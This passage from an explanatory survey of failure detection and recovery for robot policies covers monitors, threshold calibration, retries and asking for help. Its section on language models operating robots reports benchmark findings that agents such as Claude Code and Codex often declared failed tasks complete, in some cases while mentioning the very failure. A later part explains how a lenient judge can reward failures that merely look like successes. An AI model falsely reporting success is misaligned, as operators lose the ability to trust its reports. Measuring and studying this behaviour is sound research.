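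On LIBERO-Plus, the simulated benchmark with altered cameras and lighting, the combination averaged 0.94 for X-VLA and 0.72 for $\pi_{0.5}$. Sentinel's consistency check scored 1.00 for X-VLA and 0.45 for $\pi_{0.5}$, so a monitor that is nearly perfect for one policy can work poorly for another.

The clearest advantage of VLA-FAIL is that it slows the policy very little. It lengthened one run of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 77 to 78 milliseconds and one run of X-VLA from 136 to 139. The computation needed beforehand took about an hour for $\pi_{0.5}$ on one task's data. That computation requires the fine-tuning data, which a company that buys a finished policy may not have.

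### Finding the moment of failure

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) address the problem with SAFE's labels by having people mark when a failure begins. To limit the work, they first train a detector on automatic labels, which score a moment as more suspicious if successive action chunks disagree or the movements are large. People then label only the rollouts on which this detector is least certain, about 15% of those available from the training tasks.

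The tests used seven simulated tasks that the detector hadn't trained on. With $\pi_0$, the detector told failing moments from normal ones with an AUROC of 91%, compared with 77% for SAFE. With OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time, the better of the detector's two versions got 67% and SAFE got 68%.

With only the automatic labels, the detector for $\pi_0$ scored 31%, which is much worse than guessing. The likely reason is that $\pi_0$ often repeats an unsuccessful grasp, as Ma and colleagues found. Successive chunks in such a loop closely resemble each other, so the automatic labels marked the loops as normal. OpenVLA more often stopped moving, and a variant of $\pi_0$ called $\pi_0$-FAST tended to swing the arm about. A monitor tuned to one policy's typical failure can thus be systematically wrong about another's.

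A retry loop is still a useful signal if the monitor is trained to recognize one. With the human labels, the version of FailureSpot that looks at one moment at a time did better on $\pi_0$ than the version with memory. The features apparently change during a failed attempt in a way the monitor can detect without a record of earlier attempts.

### Judging an action before the robot carries it out

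ReAP forecasts failure as well as detecting it. Its detector estimates from the current camera images whether the rollout is failing. Its predictor takes the action chunk the policy has just proposed and estimates what the detector's internal summary of the scene will look like after the next ten actions. The detector's final layer then scores this predicted summary. ReAP flags a failure if either part raises an alarm.

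Both parts learn from successful and failed rollouts. For a failed rollout, Liu and colleagues raise the label steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, instead of marking the whole rollout as a failure. This is only a rough guess at when things went wrong.

The predictor uses the proposed actions. Its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when it received actions from a different rollout of the same task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%.

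Across four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark, ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 80%. On a real two-armed robot running $\pi_{0.5}$, it reached 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 test rollouts per task. No other monitor in the comparison did better on any of these three tasks, though one tied on the cubes. The detector takes about 10 milliseconds, and the predictor adds 14 milliseconds to each run of the policy. On simulated tasks outside its training data, ReAP's balanced accuracy was only 68%.

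### Setting the threshold

A score becomes an alarm only when someone chooses a threshold. Most of these monitors use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the scores of successful rollouts. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Run the policy until it has succeeded $n$ times, and note the highest score in each successful rollout.
2. Sort these $n$ scores from smallest to largest.
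3. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, use the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 successful rollouts and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, because $100 \times 0.95 = 95$. A new successful rollout is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks among the old ones, and its score exceeds the threshold in only five of them. This holds whatever the scores measure and however they are distributed.

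Using the highest score of each rollout matters because a single false alarm interrupts the work. If a monitor allowed a 5% false-alarm rate at each of 100 independent moments, 99% of successful rollouts would set it off. Neighbouring moments aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but when Liu and colleagues calibrated each moment separately, the balanced accuracy of ReAP's detector on OpenVLA still fell from 74% to 62%.

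With few rollouts, the threshold depends on the most extreme scores. For 20 successes and a 5% target, the position is 20, so the threshold is the highest score. One odd but successful rollout can then set the threshold so high that the monitor misses nearly all failures. When Seligmann and colleagues calibrated VLA-FAIL on 20 rollouts with $\pi_{0.5}$, it raised no false alarms on the Mixer task but caught only 33% of failures. On the Drawer task, it caught 69% of failures but also interrupted a third of the successful rollouts.

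Part of the excess comes from using two scores. If each has a 5% false-alarm target, the combined rate can reach 10%. Giving each a 2.5% target would keep the total within 5%, but it would raise the thresholds, so the monitor would miss more failures.

The calculation assumes that the new rollout is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that nothing distinguishes it from them except that it came later. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the scores of successful laboratory rollouts follow a bell curve, and a customer's kitchen raises the average by one standard deviation because the worktop and the light are unfamiliar. The false-alarm rate then rises from 5% to 26%, although the policy may still be working well. A shifted camera or a new version of the policy can also move the scores, and nothing in the monitor shows that its threshold has become invalid.

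Detection can also get worse on new tasks. Park and colleagues found that a Mahalanobis distance on OpenVLA's features had a balanced accuracy of 67% on familiar tasks and 51% on new ones. VLA-FAIL computes the same kind of distance more carefully, but for policies fine-tuned on the task at hand, so its results may not carry over to a VLA that receives new instructions every day.

Recalibrating on site restores the false-alarm rate, but collecting 99 successful runs takes about ten hours if each run lasts five minutes and resetting the scene takes another minute. The calibration limits only false alarms and doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

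### When most rollouts succeed

Researchers test monitors on policies that fail often, because they need failures to detect. A robot that is good enough to sell fails much less often, and this changes what an alarm means. Take a policy that fails in 2% of rollouts and a monitor that catches 90% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 rollouts:

| | Rollouts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 20 | 18 |
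| Successful | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are correct. If the same monitor were used on a policy that fails half the time, 95% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at a 2% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%.

The same calculation applies to ReAP's published alarm counts. In one run with a 15% target for each of its two parts, ReAP caught 62 of 75 failures by OpenVLA and wrongly flagged 21 of 75 successes. For $\pi_0$, it caught 51 of 60 failures and wrongly flagged 3 of 90 successes. At a 2% failure rate, about 6% of the alarms for OpenVLA and about 34% of those for $\pi_0$ would be correct.

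How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. If the robot pauses for a second and looks again, three false alarms for each real one may be fine. But if every alarm calls a remote operator who supervises a dozen robots, the operator will probably start to dismiss alarms at that rate.

### Whether the warning comes in time

Liu and colleagues compared the time of each alarm with the start of the failure. On simulated tasks, ReAP's alarms came before the failure began, on average by 8% of the rollout's length for OpenVLA and 4.5% for $\pi_0$. For failed rollouts of 535 frames, those leads are about 43 and 24 frames. Another monitor, FIPER, caught 51 of OpenVLA's 75 failures, but its alarms came on average half a rollout after the failure began.

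These leads are less reassuring than they look because a language model estimated when each failure began, and the averages leave out failures that the monitor missed. A monitor can also get a long lead by raising alarms indiscriminately. The longest lead for $\pi_0$, 12%, came from a monitor with a balanced accuracy of 53%, barely better than guessing.

How early an alarm must come depends on the failure. A robot stuck in a retry loop usually does little damage, so an alarm after ten seconds can still save minutes of wasted work. But a glass that falls off a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in 0.43 seconds. VLA-FAIL's chunk disagreement score is smoothed, which makes it too slow for that. If the disagreement jumps to a constant high level, the smoothed score needs seven new chunks to get halfway there, which takes 3.5 seconds at one chunk every half second. Feature distance is not smoothed,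 so it can raise an alarm at the first unusual observation, but no earlier.

ReAP's predictor can in principle stop a bad movement before it starts, but its forecast covers ten actions, or 0.2 seconds at $\pi_0$'s rate, and the robot may execute 25 before its next observation. Longer forecasts of 20 or 30 actions worked slightly worse. Limits on speed and force are still more dependable protection when a hand is about to hit something hard.

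In the real-robot tests, Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms but let the robot continue, so their results can't show how many failures a timely stop would have prevented.

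## Reporting success after failure: language models that operate robots

In a simulated test, a language model controlled a robot arm that had to stand dominoes in a row so that a pendulum would topple them onto a bell. The model reported that it had placed four upright dominoes and that a blue one "fell during handling", and it declared the task complete. The fallen domino was the one next to the pendulum, so the pendulum could not start the chain. The monitors in the previous section look for erratic or unusual movement, so they may miss a failure like this if the arm withdraws smoothly.

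*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models that operate robots report success after failing. The study tested two coding agents connected to a robot, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Each agent attempted 30 tasks with 13 sets of commands, from single joint angles to ready-made skills such as picking up an object. An episode ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of replies or time. A separate program then used the recorded positions of the objects to determine whether the task had succeeded, and the agent was never told the result.

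Claude Code failed in 117 of 390 episodes and declared 96 of those failures (82.1%) complete. Codex declared 78 of its 110 failures (70.9%) complete. These counts were calculated from the published percentages. Both agents also declared every successful episode complete, so about three in four of their claims of success were correct. Claude Code declared 95% of its episodes complete but succeeded in 70%, and Codex declared 92% complete but succeeded in 72%.

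These episodes all ran in simulation, with one layout per task. When five of the tasks were run on a real arm, Claude Code succeeded in 39% of episodes and Codex in 57%. In one of the failures, Claude Code wrote a program that placed three dominoes without checking their spacing, and then declared success.

### What the last pictures showed

After every reply that moved an arm, the software sent the agent new images from all cameras, so the agents usually had the evidence they needed to tell whether they had succeeded. To test this, Bai and colleagues gave the final images and the instruction to GPT-6 Astra in a fresh session with no record of the episode. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. It also confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's.

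GPT-6 Astra is also the model inside Codex, so the same model missed failures while operating the robot and recognised most of them afterwards from the same pictures. Claude Code made 69.7% of its claims, and Codex 92.1% of its claims, without asking to look again.

The acting agent may have reported success for at least two reasons. By the end of an episode, its input contains a long record of its own plans and commands, most of which went through, and "task complete" is a natural way to continue such a record. The fresh session had no such record. It was also asked a direct question, whereas the acting agent did not have to compare the picture with the instruction before it stopped. The experiment changed both things at once, so it can't separate their effects. Misreading the image is not the whole explanation, because the agent's message in the domino task mentions the fall. In a chess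 task, Codex also noted that the white knight was lying on its side but still declared the task complete.

The judge's figures cover 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune on a xylophone, because the judge rejected many true completions on those tasks. They also left out folding a T-shirt, which neither agent managed.

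On tasks with a visible result, having a judge check an agent's claims of success looks like an easy remedy. About 26 of every 100 claims by Claude Code are false. If the judge rejected true and false claims at the same rates on all tasks, it would reject 18 of the false claims and three or four of the 74 true ones. About 10% of the remaining claims would then be false, or about 5% for Codex. These estimates come from an offline analysis, and in practice an agent might respond to a rejection by damaging something that was already right.

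### Why reporting failed actions changed little

As another remedy, Bai and colleagues added a check after each grasp and placement, based only on the robot's own readings and its cameras. In one version, the software told the agent when an action had failed. In another, it also retried the action. They tested each version in 60 episodes.

| After a failed action, the software | Failed episodes | Declared complete | Share |
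|---|---|---|---|
| did nothing | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| told the agent | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| told the agent and retried | 20 | 15 | 75% |

The share of failures declared complete fell, but the number of false claims barely changed. Differences of one or two episodes could easily be due to chance.

The main weakness is that the checks covered individual actions, while the claims were about whole tasks. If a robot stands four dominoes upright exactly where the agent wanted them, all four placements pass, even if the agent chose positions too far apart for the chain to work. The checks also agreed with human labels for 97% of grasps but only 80% of placements, where reliability mattered more. Retries seldom helped, since only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp.

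### The same models in other tests

How often a model reports a failed task as complete varies widely from test to test, even for the same model. In the robot part of *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents operated a simulated two-armed robot through a control panel with camera views, arm buttons, a Done button and a Give up button. The tasks required them to follow an unusual rule, such as loading blocks into a box in a particular colour order. GPT-6 Astra pressed Done in 24% of its failed runs and gave up in the other 76%. Claude Opus 5.5 pressed Done in 56% of its failed runs.

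*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 25 simulated tasks with three attempts each. An agent ended an attempt with a command that contained a written report and a claim of success or failure. Lyu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 in both Claude Code and their own control program, which they call the reference harness.

| Test | Agent | Failures declared successful | Success claims that were false |
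|---|---|---|---|
| RUIBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 26% |
| RUIBench | GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 22% |
| ICLWorld | Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | about 60% |
| ICLWorld | GPT-6 Astra | 24% | about 41% |
| CodeActionBench | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 34% | 27% |
| CodeActionBench | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 27% | 27% |
| CodeActionBench | GPT-6 Astra | 15% | 5% |

The last column for ICLWorld and CodeActionBench is calculated from the published figures, assuming for ICLWorld that every successful run ended with Done.

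One column can improve while the other worsens because they depend on how often the agent fails. Claude Opus 5.5 admitted failure more readily in ICLWorld than in RUIBench, but it failed in nearly three quarters of the ICLWorld runs, so most of its success claims there were probably false. The last column matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a robot's message.

An agent that runs out of time makes no claim about whether it succeeded. In CodeActionBench, this happened in 18 of Claude Code's 41 failed attempts and 11 of the reference harness's 38. Among the failures where the agent did make a claim, both configurations declared success 48% of the time (11 of 23 and 13 of 27). The gap between their rates in the table therefore comes from the budget limits. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, so there is almost no data on how it judges its own attempts.

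Difficulty probably matters too, because a failure that leaves every block on the table is easier to recognise than one that leaves a domino slightly out of line. About 85% of GPT-6 Astra's failed robot runs in ICLWorld earned no partial credit, which may help explain why it gave up so often. But Claude Opus 5.5's failures earned partial credit just as rarely, and if the two sets of figures cover the same runs, it still pressed Done in at least 40% of its failed runs without reaching any milestone.

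The three tests also differed in how agents could give up. ICLWorld showed a Give up button next to Done. In CodeActionBench, the agent had to state whether it had succeeded and was instructed to end the attempt if it could not proceed. RUIBench had a separate command for giving up, which agents could not call from inside their programs. Agents seem likely to answer more honestly when they have to choose between success and failure than when they have a command that simply means "done". This is a guess, because no test changed only the stopping command.

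The opposite error, reporting failure after a success, was rare. In CodeActionBench, GPT-6 Astra made it in one of its 55 successes, and Claude Opus 5 in one of 71.

### Scoring the world and the report separately

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, introduced a test called VIGIL that separates what an agent did from what it reported. An agent moves through simulated homes, sees only what is in front of it, and receives no message about whether its actions worked. It has to end each episode with a report such as "success", "fail", "open" or "off". The first score, $W$, is 1 if the goal holds in the world at the end and 0 otherwise. The second is

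$$B = W \times [\text{the agent filed a report}] \times [\text{the report matches the world}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false.

The separation shows that some models fail to report success while others file false reports. InternVL3.5, an open model, and Doubao-Seed-1.8 both reached the goal in about 40% of 1,000 episodes, but their average scores on $B$ were 17% and 37%. InternVL3.5 never filed a report in 201 of the 399 episodes in which it reached the goal, and most of its actions after reaching it were further navigation. Claude Sonnet 4 filed a false report in 70% of all episodes, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54%.

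These models are older than those in the tests above, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. One finding is still relevant to why agents falsely report success. For ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress, not even moving closer to the object. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may misjudge the scene or may use the report as a default way to end the attempt.

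They then told the agents when an object was out of reach or something blocked the way. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already reported accurately, reached the goal 14 percentage points more often, and its score on $B$ rose by nearly as much. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its score on $B$ rose by only 1 point, and the share of its episodes that ended without a report rose by 8.5 points. As in RUIBench, information about single actions did not teach an agent to judge the whole task.

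The score $B$ is 0 for an agent that fails, whether it admits the failure or claims success. Training a model to maximise $B$ would give it no reason to admit failure, so the separate count of false reports is essential.

### Two meanings of hallucination

People often call a false success claim a hallucination. Robotics researchers also use the term "action hallucination" for a command that is physically impossible or unsuited to the scene, such as a path through a solid object.

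Some impossible actions are hard to avoid for policies that turn random noise into movement, because a small change in the starting noise changes the path only slightly. In the vase example from the first section, $\pi_0$ is equally likely to pass the vase on either side. If the noise changes gradually from a value that gives a left-hand path to one that gives a right-hand path, the path also shifts gradually, and somewhere in between it has to cross the vase.

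The chance of landing on such a path depends on how abruptly the network responds. Let $w$ be the width of the blocked zone and $L$ the furthest the path can shift for one unit of change in the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and the two sides are equally likely, then

$$P(\text{path crosses the vase}) \ge 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{2L}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. With a blocked zone of 20 centimetres and a limit of one metre per unit of noise, at least 8% of paths hit the vase. At ten metres per unit, the minimum is 0.8%. A more abrupt network lowers the risk but never brings it to zero, and abrupt functions are harder to learn.

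The argument doesn't apply to a policy that always passes the vase on the same side. A policy that chooses its actions from a list of tokens, as RT-2 does, can jump from one side to the other without passing through the middle. A robot may also correct a bad path if it looks again before it reaches the vase.

Software can catch many impossible actions before the arm moves. RUIBench's real-arm setup previewed each path and checked it against workspace and joint limits. Checking for the vase also requires knowing its position. False claims of success are harder to catch this way because every movement before the claim may have been possible.

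### When a model's verdict becomes training data

Developers often need to know which of thousands of episodes succeeded so they can train on those. When Bai and colleagues taught a small model to operate the robot, part of the training data came from a larger model's episodes, and they kept only those their scoring program had marked as successful. In simulation, that program can read the exact position of every object. A real robot provides no such record, so developers may be tempted to have a vision-language model judge the camera images instead.

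Suppose the judge accepts a share $a$ of true successes and a share $b$ of failures, and the policy succeeds with probability $p$. The share of failures among the episodes that pass the filter is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

The table uses $a = 95\%$ and $b = 30\%$, close to what the fresh judge achieved on Claude Code's episodes. Those were failures that the agent had mistaken for successes, so a judge may do better on ordinary failures.

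| True success rate of the policy | Failures among the accepted episodes |
|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 10% | 74% |

The filter works worst when the policy is weak, which is when developers need it most. If the original policy succeeds 10% of the time, a new policy cloned from the accepted episodes would mostly copy failures.

The same judge can also supply the reward when a policy learns by trial and error. If the judge accepts every kind of failure equally often, the average reward is $b + (a-b)\,p$. A policy with a higher true success rate still gets a higher average reward, but the difference is smaller and learning is slower.

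The problem becomes serious when the judge accepts some failures more readily than others. A careful policy might succeed 70% of the time and fail in obvious ways, so that the judge accepts only 10% of its failures. Its average reward is about 0.70. A sloppy policy might succeed only 50% of the time, but its failures look right in the picture, and the judge accepts 90% of them. Its average reward is about 0.93. Training would push the robot towards the sloppy policy, raising the measured success rate while lowering the real one.

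A partial safeguard is to have people check a random sample of episodes, both accepted and rejected, and estimate $a$ and $b$ from it. If the judge reports a success rate $m$, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

With the values above, a reported 60% corresponds to a true rate of about 46%. It also helps to have a second signal that doesn't depend on the camera. The Google arms in the section on wear checked whether the gripper had closed completely, which would catch an empty gripper that the camera view hides. Developers have to repeat the human check as training goes on, because a policy that learns from the judge's rewards will drift towards failures that the judge marks as successes, and the old estimate of $b$ will then be too low.

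## Retrying and asking for help: the espresso-making robot π*0.6

Physical Intelligence trained $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a policy that makes espresso on a professional machine, with human help. People judged which attempts succeeded, and an operator took over when the robot made a mistake. The developers trained the policy on these corrections. Physical Intelligence's paper $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (2025) shows the robot making drinks from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night.

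Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) mention a 13-hour espresso run in *π*0.6*, so the two accounts may describe different runs. Neither figure is a success rate. A robot that makes 20 attempts an hour and succeeds in 90% would still fail twice an hour, however long it runs.

The robot has two arms and three cameras, and its test is to make a double espresso. It fills the portafilter (the handled metal basket that holds the coffee) from the grinder, presses the grounds down, locks the portafilter into the machine, extracts the shot into a cup and serves it. It has 200 seconds to finish, and dropping the portafilter or spilling coffee counts as a failure.

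### How Recap trains the policy

The training method, Recap, combines demonstrations, corrections and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). It starts from a VLA already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks.

1. The developers fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations of the new task.
2. The robot attempts the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who can take over. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
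3. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
4. Software uses these estimates to label each recorded action as good or bad. Corrections always count as good.
5. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, and receives the label as an extra line of text. In use, that line always asks for good actions.

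Steps 2 to 5 can then repeat. For espresso, the developers ran them once, using 414 attempts by the robot alone and 429 with corrections.

The label in step 4 depends on the advantage, which compares the progress in one second with the time spent. The robot takes 50 steps a second, so

$$A_t = V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t) - 50$$

where $V(o)$ is minus the estimated number of steps left. Suppose the estimate is 60 seconds, or 3,000 steps. If it is 58 seconds one second later, the advantage is +50. If the robot has meanwhile gripped the portafilter at a bad angle and the estimate rises to 70 seconds, the advantage is −550. The developers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own actions count as good.

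A robot's mistake may not cause trouble until later in the task. If the robot grips a portafilter at the wrong angle, the problem appears only when it tries to lock the portafilter into the machine. An operator who takes over at that point demonstrates how to rescue the insertion. The value function can also mark the earlier grasp as bad if it has learned to recognise a crooked grip.

Like the expert's answers in DAgger, corrections cover situations that the policy's own mistakes created, which demonstrations seldom cover. But corrections are a poor way to teach speed or smoothness, because an operator who takes over interrupts the motion, and operators differ in skill. Once the robot folds T-shirts nearly as fast as a person, there is little left to correct, and the developers used no corrections for that task.

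### What changed on each task

The table compares the final policy with one fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | New attempts used for training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | successes per hour more than doubled; success rate above 90% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 s | two rounds of 600 alone and 360 with corrections | successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled; success rate about 90% for folding and for labelling |
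| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | two rounds of 300 alone | successes per hour up 50%; success rate above 90% after the first round |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | successes per hour more than doubled; success rate still below 90% |

Amin and colleagues write that failures on the harder tasks fell by about half. Physical Intelligence also writes that the espresso success rate more than doubled. If that rate ended above 90%, it started below 50%, and failures fell at least fivefold. The two statements can't describe the same comparison, and the safer reading is that failures at least halved.

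It is also hard to separate the effect of corrections from that of practice. The T-shirt results show that practice alone can help. In another test, the robot reached 97% success at folding one shirt with the collar facing up. Amin and colleagues present this as learning without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment.

Recap still relies on people to label attempts, reset the scene and step in. The robot also explores little, mostly trying variations of what it already does. If none of them works, a person has to show it a new approach.

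### When a second attempt helps

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 80\%$, a robot that gets three independent attempts succeeds 99.2% of the time. But a policy that receives nearly the same image may make the same bad grasp again, as the fridge-opening robot in the section on memory did. A failed attempt can also knock the object over or break it.

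| What happens after a failure ($p$ = 80%) | One attempt | Two | Three | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts are independent | 80% | 96% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Half of the first failures would repeat every time | 80% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| All failures repeat | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Attempts are independent, but 30% of failures ruin the object | 80% | 91% | 93% | 93% |

In the second row, 10% of the objects are impossible for the policy, and no number of attempts helps with those.

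*CarryOn* (2026) describes a real case in which a recovery program repeatedly failed to grasp a bottle of barbecue sauce. In three failed recoveries, it planned all six grasps at a height of 66 millimetres, and each time the hand jammed at about 110 millimetres. After the software raised the stored height to 105 millimetres, 11 of the 14 remaining episodes succeeded, bringing the total to 17 of 20, up from 3 at the start. To avoid making things worse after a failed recovery, the program opens the gripper only once the hand has returned to a safe position.

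A robot also has to notice that an attempt has failed. Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *FoRe* that many policies don't because the joint readings after a missed grasp look just like those of a demonstrator carrying the object, so the policy continues as if it were holding the object. In their method, a controller switches to a separate retry policy when the gripper's suction is on but a force sensor registers no load. The retry policy practises from staged failures, with the arm in a carrying pose and the object still on the table.

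On a real arm, the method raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 48% to 70% over 120 trials. In simulation, Peng and colleagues added its parts to another VLA one at a time. The VLA alone succeeded in 69% of trials, and separate policies for grasping and carrying raised this to 76%. Retrying with the ordinary grasping policy raised it to 82%, and retrying with the practised policy raised it to 88%. Retries therefore account for 12 of the 19 percentage points gained. The controller only checks for a dropped object after first contact, so it can't help if the gripper never touches the object.

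### Retries that nobody demonstrated

Robots sometimes retry without being trained to. In *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a University of Toronto engineering student describes six weeks of training a simulated humanoid on 22 household tasks. When the robot missed a grasp, it backed up, turned and tried again. After hitting a door frame, it changed its angle. The student writes that no demonstration contained this behaviour. The student does not say how often the robot retried, but its final score was 1.78%, so the retries seldom led to a finished task.

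The student's project was an entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the report on that year's winning entry, also describes retries that appeared on their own, but they were too rare to raise the score much. More often, the gripper closed on air and the robot got stuck, because the training data contained almost no examples of reopening the gripper. The developers added a rule that opens the gripper if it is fully closed at a stage where it never was in the demonstrations. The rule roughly doubled success on selected tasks where missed grasps were common.

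The same team trained a later policy on 100 tasks instead of 50. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report that the new policy tries to recover more often and with less hesitation. In one episode it dropped a beetroot, picked it up and carried on. A likely reason is that a policy trained on many tasks has seen many objects lying in many places, so a dropped beetroot looks like the start of an ordinary pick-up.

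Larchenko and colleagues write that the training data contained no recovery examples. But they mention retries by the demonstrators when describing how they labelled the demonstrations, so the data probably did contain some. They do not report the number of successful recoveries. On ten tasks that they reviewed in both years, poor dexterity accounted for about 30 failures each year.

### Steering away from failed movements

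A policy can also learn from failures that nobody corrects. Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, let $\pi_{0.5}$ run and collected its failed rollouts. They then trained two action generators on top of the same vision-language model, one on successes and one on failures. Both predict how to turn noise into actions. At each step, the software combines the two predictions:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{succ}} - \lambda\,\epsilon_{\text{fail}}, \qquad \lambda = \alpha\,\bigl(1-\cos(\epsilon_{\text{succ}}, \epsilon_{\text{fail}})\bigr)$$

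When the two predictions point the same way, their cosine is 1 and $\lambda$ is zero. Successful and failed attempts often begin with the same reach towards the object, so the failure generator has little effect during that reach and the most effect where the two kinds of attempt diverge. This reduces the labelling problem that SAFE had.

When a real arm had to pick up a yellow cube, the push raised success from 50% to 92% over 50 trials. From one starting position, successes rose from 0 of 10 to 8 of 10. The test covered only one simple task, but it used the same trained network with and without the push, so the comparison isolates the effect of the push.

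In simulation, Zheng and colleagues also had a motion planner repair failed attempts and added the repaired versions to the training data. On a task with a bowl and a spoon, the success rate was 39% with neither remedy, 45% with the repaired attempts, 51% with the push and 57% with both. With unfamiliar objects, most of the improvement came from the repaired attempts. They raised the success rate for lifting an unfamiliar cylinder from 15% to 53%, and the full method reached 63%.

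### Asking before acting

Sometimes the robot could do either of two things well but doesn't know which one the person wants. KnowNo, a method that Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes a robot ask in such cases. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. The software discards the unlikely ones. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks.

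The cut-off comes from the kind of conformal calibration that the monitors use. Suppose the developers collect 19 practice scenes and mark the right action in each. They sort the probabilities that the model gave to the right actions from highest to lowest. For a 90% target, the cut-off is the probability at position $\lceil 20 \times 0.9\rceil = 18$, say 0.25. In a new scene of the same kind, there is at least a 90% chance that the right action is among those with a probability of 0.25 or more.

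Now a person asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter:

| Action | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl into the microwave | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Metal bowl into the microwave | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Anything else | 0.11 | 0.02 |

With a cut-off of 0.25, two actions remain for the first instruction, so the robot asks which bowl. For the second, only one action remains, so the robot acts.

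A stricter target makes the robot ask more often. For a 95% target, the cut-off is the lowest of the 19 probabilities, say 0.07. The metal bowl then also remains an option for the second instruction, so the robot asks a question that the person has already answered. People who get many such questions will probably start to answer without thinking.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a question takes ten seconds of someone's time and fetching the wrong bowl wastes two minutes, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above about 8%. If the mistake could start a fire, asking is worthwhile at a much lower chance, but KnowNo's target does not distinguish between the two mistakes.

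The guarantee covers only the choice of action. If the robot chooses correctly 90% of the time and its grasp works 80% of the time, it succeeds in about 72% of cases. Like a monitor's threshold, the cut-off becomes unreliable when the scenes change. A robot that is confidently wrong, like the one that took the upright white cup in Spa-Bench, won't ask for help.

### What one sentence can fix

A person who watches a robot fail can often say what went wrong. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested how far that goes without retraining the policy. They ran $\pi_{0.5}$ and another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, on 90 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions and sorted the failures into four kinds:

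| Kind of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task, e.g. took the wrong one of several identical bowls | 47% | 50% |
| Picked the wrong object | 25% | 22% |
| Reached the right object but moved too far, too little or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Finished the first step and abandoned the second | 5% | 7% |

The method addresses only the third kind. A person writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns it into a direction, a size and a time window, and the software adds that small push to the policy's actions.

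On a real arm whose base the researchers had moved, the policy picked and placed a familiar object in 10 of 30 trials. When given one written sentence for each failing run of ten trials, it succeeded in all 30, and again in a second set of 30. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 of 30. Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 of 30 because the policy had no workable plan for those tasks.

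The same push can make the robot fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. In a simulated microwave task, it turned 5 of 9 failed episodes into successes but 8 of 41 successful ones into failures. The push works best when the robot makes the same mistake every time, which is when plain retrying is useless. In simulation, the researchers replayed the push only after failures, and they didn't test how many of those failures a plain second attempt would have fixed. They also wrote all the corrections themselves. When GPT-5 mini, a small language model, wrote corrections in the same format from the same videos, none worked.

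For misunderstood tasks, the largest group of failures, a question seems more useful than a push. But the policy must be able to use the answer, and "the middle one" won't help if it misread "middle". In Spa-Bench, by contrast, the policies did much better once the instruction named the target directly.

### Help from a larger model or a remote operator

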